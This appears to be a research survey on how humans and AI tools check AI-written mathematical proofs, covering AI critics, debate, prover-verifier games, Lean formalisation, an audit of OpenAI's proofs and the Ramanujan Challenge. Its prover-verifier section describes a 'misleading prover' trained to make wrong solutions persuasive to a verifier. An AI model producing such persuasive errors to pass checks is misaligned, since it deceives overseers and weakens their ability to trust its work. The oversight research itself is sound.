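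An AI critic may find the right step and still misjudge how serious the problem is. In *ProofCouncil*, GPT-5.5 Pro reviewed the wrongly accepted solution and partly identified the weak point, but asked only for minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions after seeing a human solution. Ma and colleagues found something similar with their AI grader, whose scores were more than a point too high for 10.8% of solutions and more than a point too low for 12.2%. The grader gave too much credit to a solution by Gemini that built an elaborate argument about paths but never checked that the paths don't cross, which the proof required. An AI's criticism is therefore more useful for deciding where to start reading than for judging the solution.

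Researchers need solutions with known errors to measure how good critics are, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that accurate labels for long solutions are expensive. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch. Three are correct, and the rest contain 24 known errors in total. Any criticism that matches none of these errors counts as a false alarm. The rule is reasonable, but it penalises a critic for finding a real error that the referees missed.

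### How much AI help improves human verdicts

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI model's suggestions affect people's accuracy on questions where GPT-5 mini was least confident. The questions covered areas such as general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% the model scored alone.

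Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. The second gain wasn't statistically significant, though the help may still have been useful on those questions. The model was wrong on about 62% of the questions, so if the 5.3-point gain is real, it makes up a third of the total improvement. People may sometimes have chosen the model's second answer when its first was wrong.

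*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) asked people to review an AI model's work instead of solving the problem themselves. On mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 46.1% of the time. People did worse than the model when they answered on their own, but they were right 53.1% of the time when they reviewed its answers and 56.3% of the time when they reviewed its criticism of an answer. Reviewing therefore seems easier than solving, but even at their best, people were wrong on more than four questions in ten.

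### Arguments for both sides

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each model will expose the other's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version with 192 people without special knowledge of the subjects. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Everyone could talk to the model before answering, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

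Arguments for both sides helped people when the model was wrong, but gave them no advantage overall. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so if the arguments raised accuracy by ten points on those, a fall of just over three points on the rest would cancel the gain. A grader who suspects that a solution is wrong may still benefit from reading the case against it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people working alone. They concluded that the people working with the model probably knew some answers that it got wrong, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

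Debates with a real opponent have had better results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were 70.1% accurate on controversial factual claims after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. In one comparison, the accuracy of AI judges whose initial answers were mostly wrong fell from 13% to 8% after a debate. When a single adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy rose from 11% to 21% among such judges, but fell from 92% to 75% among judges whose initial answers were mostly right.

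Nobody in these experiments debated whether a proof was sound. Such a debate would end quickly if the critic could name a counterexample. For example, if the author claims that (a − b)(b − c)(c − a) is never positive, the critic can refute the claim with a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2, which make the product 2. But if a step is true and the author just hasn't justified it, no counterexample exists. The judge then has to decide how much justification the proof needs, and mathematicians disagree about that too.

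### Training models to write checkable solutions

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used a *prover-verifier game* to train a model to write mathematical solutions that are easier to check. A helpful prover writes correct solutions and a misleading prover writes wrong ones, and both get a higher reward when a weaker model, the verifier, rates their solution highly. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones by comparing them with known answers. The provers and verifier then train again, which exposes the verifier to persuasive errors of the kind that training on human approval can encourage. If the game works, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions and rejects all wrong ones.

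*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports Kirchner's finding that the training made solutions easier to check for people with limited time. But the trained model solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to find correct answers. The other, a translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, but must keep the same answer. On school problems, the first model solved 57.0%, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. With Kim and Lee's own version of the original prover-verifier game, accuracy was only 22.3%.

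Kim and Lee didn't test their solutions on people. They noticed that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, which might help a human reader or might only mean that steps were left out. They also count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, so the verifier gets no direct training in spotting a correct answer that was guessed from sample values. A proof of a given statement has no separate answer to compare.

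Other researchers check answers when the model is used, rather than during training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes *Self-Proving Models*, a 2025 method in which a fixed program sends the model queries about each answer. The program must not accept a wrong answer, however the model replies. This is a stronger guarantee than a trained verifier can give, but someone has to write a suitable program for each kind of problem.

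### What a formal proof guarantees

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, including steps that look routine. If it accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the results the file imports. An author can leave a gap by using the placeholder "sorry" or by adding the missing claim as an axiom, but a search of the code will find both.

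A person must still judge whether the formal theorem means the same as the original claim. For example, Lean would accept a correct proof that (a − b)(b − c)(c − a) is never positive when a ≥ b ≥ c. But if the original claim was about all numbers a, b and c, it is false, and the formal theorem covers only one of the six possible orderings. A reader can at least find the extra condition in the theorem's statement, without going through the proof.

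*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) found mismatches like this among people who translated proofs into a formal language, some of whom used tools. One problem was to find every x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2. One participant proved that every solution has this form, but not that every number of this form is a solution. Every solution is also a whole number, for example, but most whole numbers aren't solutions. Some participants stated the problem incorrectly and then correctly proved what they had written.

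### The audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI, an internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote Lean versions. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports on the ten chapters, as they stood on 27 August, and found no confirmed serious error in any of the main results.

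The Lean files list no uses of "sorry" in the main formal results. One reviewer still asked for major revisions to Chapter 8 because the manuscript covers several difficult steps too briefly for anyone to check them independently, while another asked only for minor revisions. Lean's kernel checks the formal proof, not the manuscript, so a formal proof can show that a general claim is true even when the written explanation doesn't establish it.

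Human criticism can also fail because the reviewer has a faulty copy of the text. A reviewer of Chapter 6 reported an error in a condition about the probability of failure. The original manuscript uses a bar over a letter to mark failure rather than success, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer was criticising a different formula. The objection was plausible for that formula, and the public record now shows that the reviewers withdrew it.

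Chapter 4 concerns a conjecture by Alain Connes that certain infinite groups are determined by an algebra built from them. An independent researcher, who disclosed AI assistance, confirmed part of the chapter by finding two different groups with the same algebra, which disproves the conjecture. But this one pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's full theorem, which gives an infinite family of such groups.

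Sienicki and Sienicki separate four findings that a verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" would not distinguish: a confirmed error, a gap the reviewer couldn't close, an omission a reader can fill, and a check the reviewer didn't finish. The last category would help graders of any AI-written proof, because a grader who finds no error may not have checked every step.

The audit is not independent because Sienicki and Sienicki organised the reviews and wrote some of the material, including the Chapter 6 audit. They also used AI to help write the paper. Three chapters had only one report each. Some reviewers checked individual lemmas, while others looked mainly at the structure of the proof.

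### The Ramanujan Challenge

The Ramanujan Challenge attracted many AI-assisted proofs. Its organisers published eight number theory problems whose solutions they had kept private, along with two open conjectures. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code.

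The problems concern exact formulas for constants such as π. Entrants could calculate both sides of a formula to many decimal places and be almost sure it was true without a proof. Excluding older versions of the same work, there were 137 written solutions to the eight problems. Reviewers judged 54 correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed. Of the submissions whose code did only numerical checks, 6% had a correct written proof, compared with 52% of those whose code manipulated the formulas symbolically.

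Sorani and colleagues built a system to help reviewers. It runs the code and checks Lean files for placeholders and added axioms. One AI model summarises the written proof and lists possible problems, and another does the same for the code. Neither model is given the other's material, so comparing the two summaries afterwards can reveal that the code doesn't support the proof's claims. Human reviewers then reach a verdict.

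Sorani and colleagues tested the system with three AI models as graders, using the human verdicts as the standard. The graders gave 411 verdicts on written proofs, of which 249 concerned proofs that the human reviewers hadn't accepted as fully correct. Converted from percentages, these are the graders' errors:

| Graders' errors on written proofs | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
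| False acceptances, out of 249 | 29 | 20 |
| False rejections, out of 162 | 46 | 58 |

The system prevented nine false acceptances but caused twelve more false rejections. The share of accepted proofs that weren't fully correct fell from 20% to 16%. This could be a good tradeoff if a false acceptance does much more harm than rechecking a correct proof. On code, the graders' agreement with the reviewers rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, though a grader who always answered "partly correct" would also have scored 54.2%.

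These results don't show how much the system helped people. The human reviewers used the AI summaries for everything except Lean code, and nobody compared their work with and without the summaries. Only one reviewer judged each part of a submission, and the reviewers also consulted AI models, so the standard may contain mistakes.

A Lean file without placeholders isn't enough to show that a submission is correct. Reviewers accepted none of the code in submissions whose Lean files used placeholders or added axioms, and only 58% of the rest. They checked four solutions with Lean files for one of the open conjectures. One contained a complete proof, one proved only partial results, and two had major problems and didn't formalise the statement of the conjecture. To check that a file formalises the right statement, a reviewer has to read the definitions and the theorem, but not the whole proof.

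### Which tools could help with causal explanations

Some of these tools could help a grader judge a causal explanation, although the experiments described here didn't test them on one. A diagram could separate the claim that reminders made customers pay at one branch from the claim that they would work at every branch, and show the evidence for each. A reader could also enter the number of forgetful customers at another branch into a calculator and see how many extra payments to expect there. This could show that the general claim depends on how many customers forget. But the calculation would look just as convincing if forgetting had nothing to do with late payment.

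An AI critic could point out that an explanation has no comparison group, or that the company mostly reminded customers who tend to pay late. It could also suggest another cause that sounds plausible but has no evidence. A debate would at least give the grader more than one explanation to compare, but the grader would still need data to choose between them.

A grader who looks for evidence online may still be misled by a wrong answer. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online. Their confidence in the answers rose even when the answers were wrong. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but did no better overall.

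A prover-verifier game for causal explanations would need many records of events whose true causes researchers already know. Engineers have such records for failures of online services, but nobody has comparable records for most claims about medicine or society.

A formal proof can check the deductions in a causal argument but not its factual assumptions. For the trial of reminders at one branch, Lean could confirm that the reminder caused 20 of the 80 payments if the rates are exact and reminders never put anyone off paying, but it couldn't confirm either condition. Sienicki and Sienicki expect the same difficulty in their planned audits of AI-written physics, chemistry and biology, where a valid deduction usually isn't enough to settle a scientific claim.
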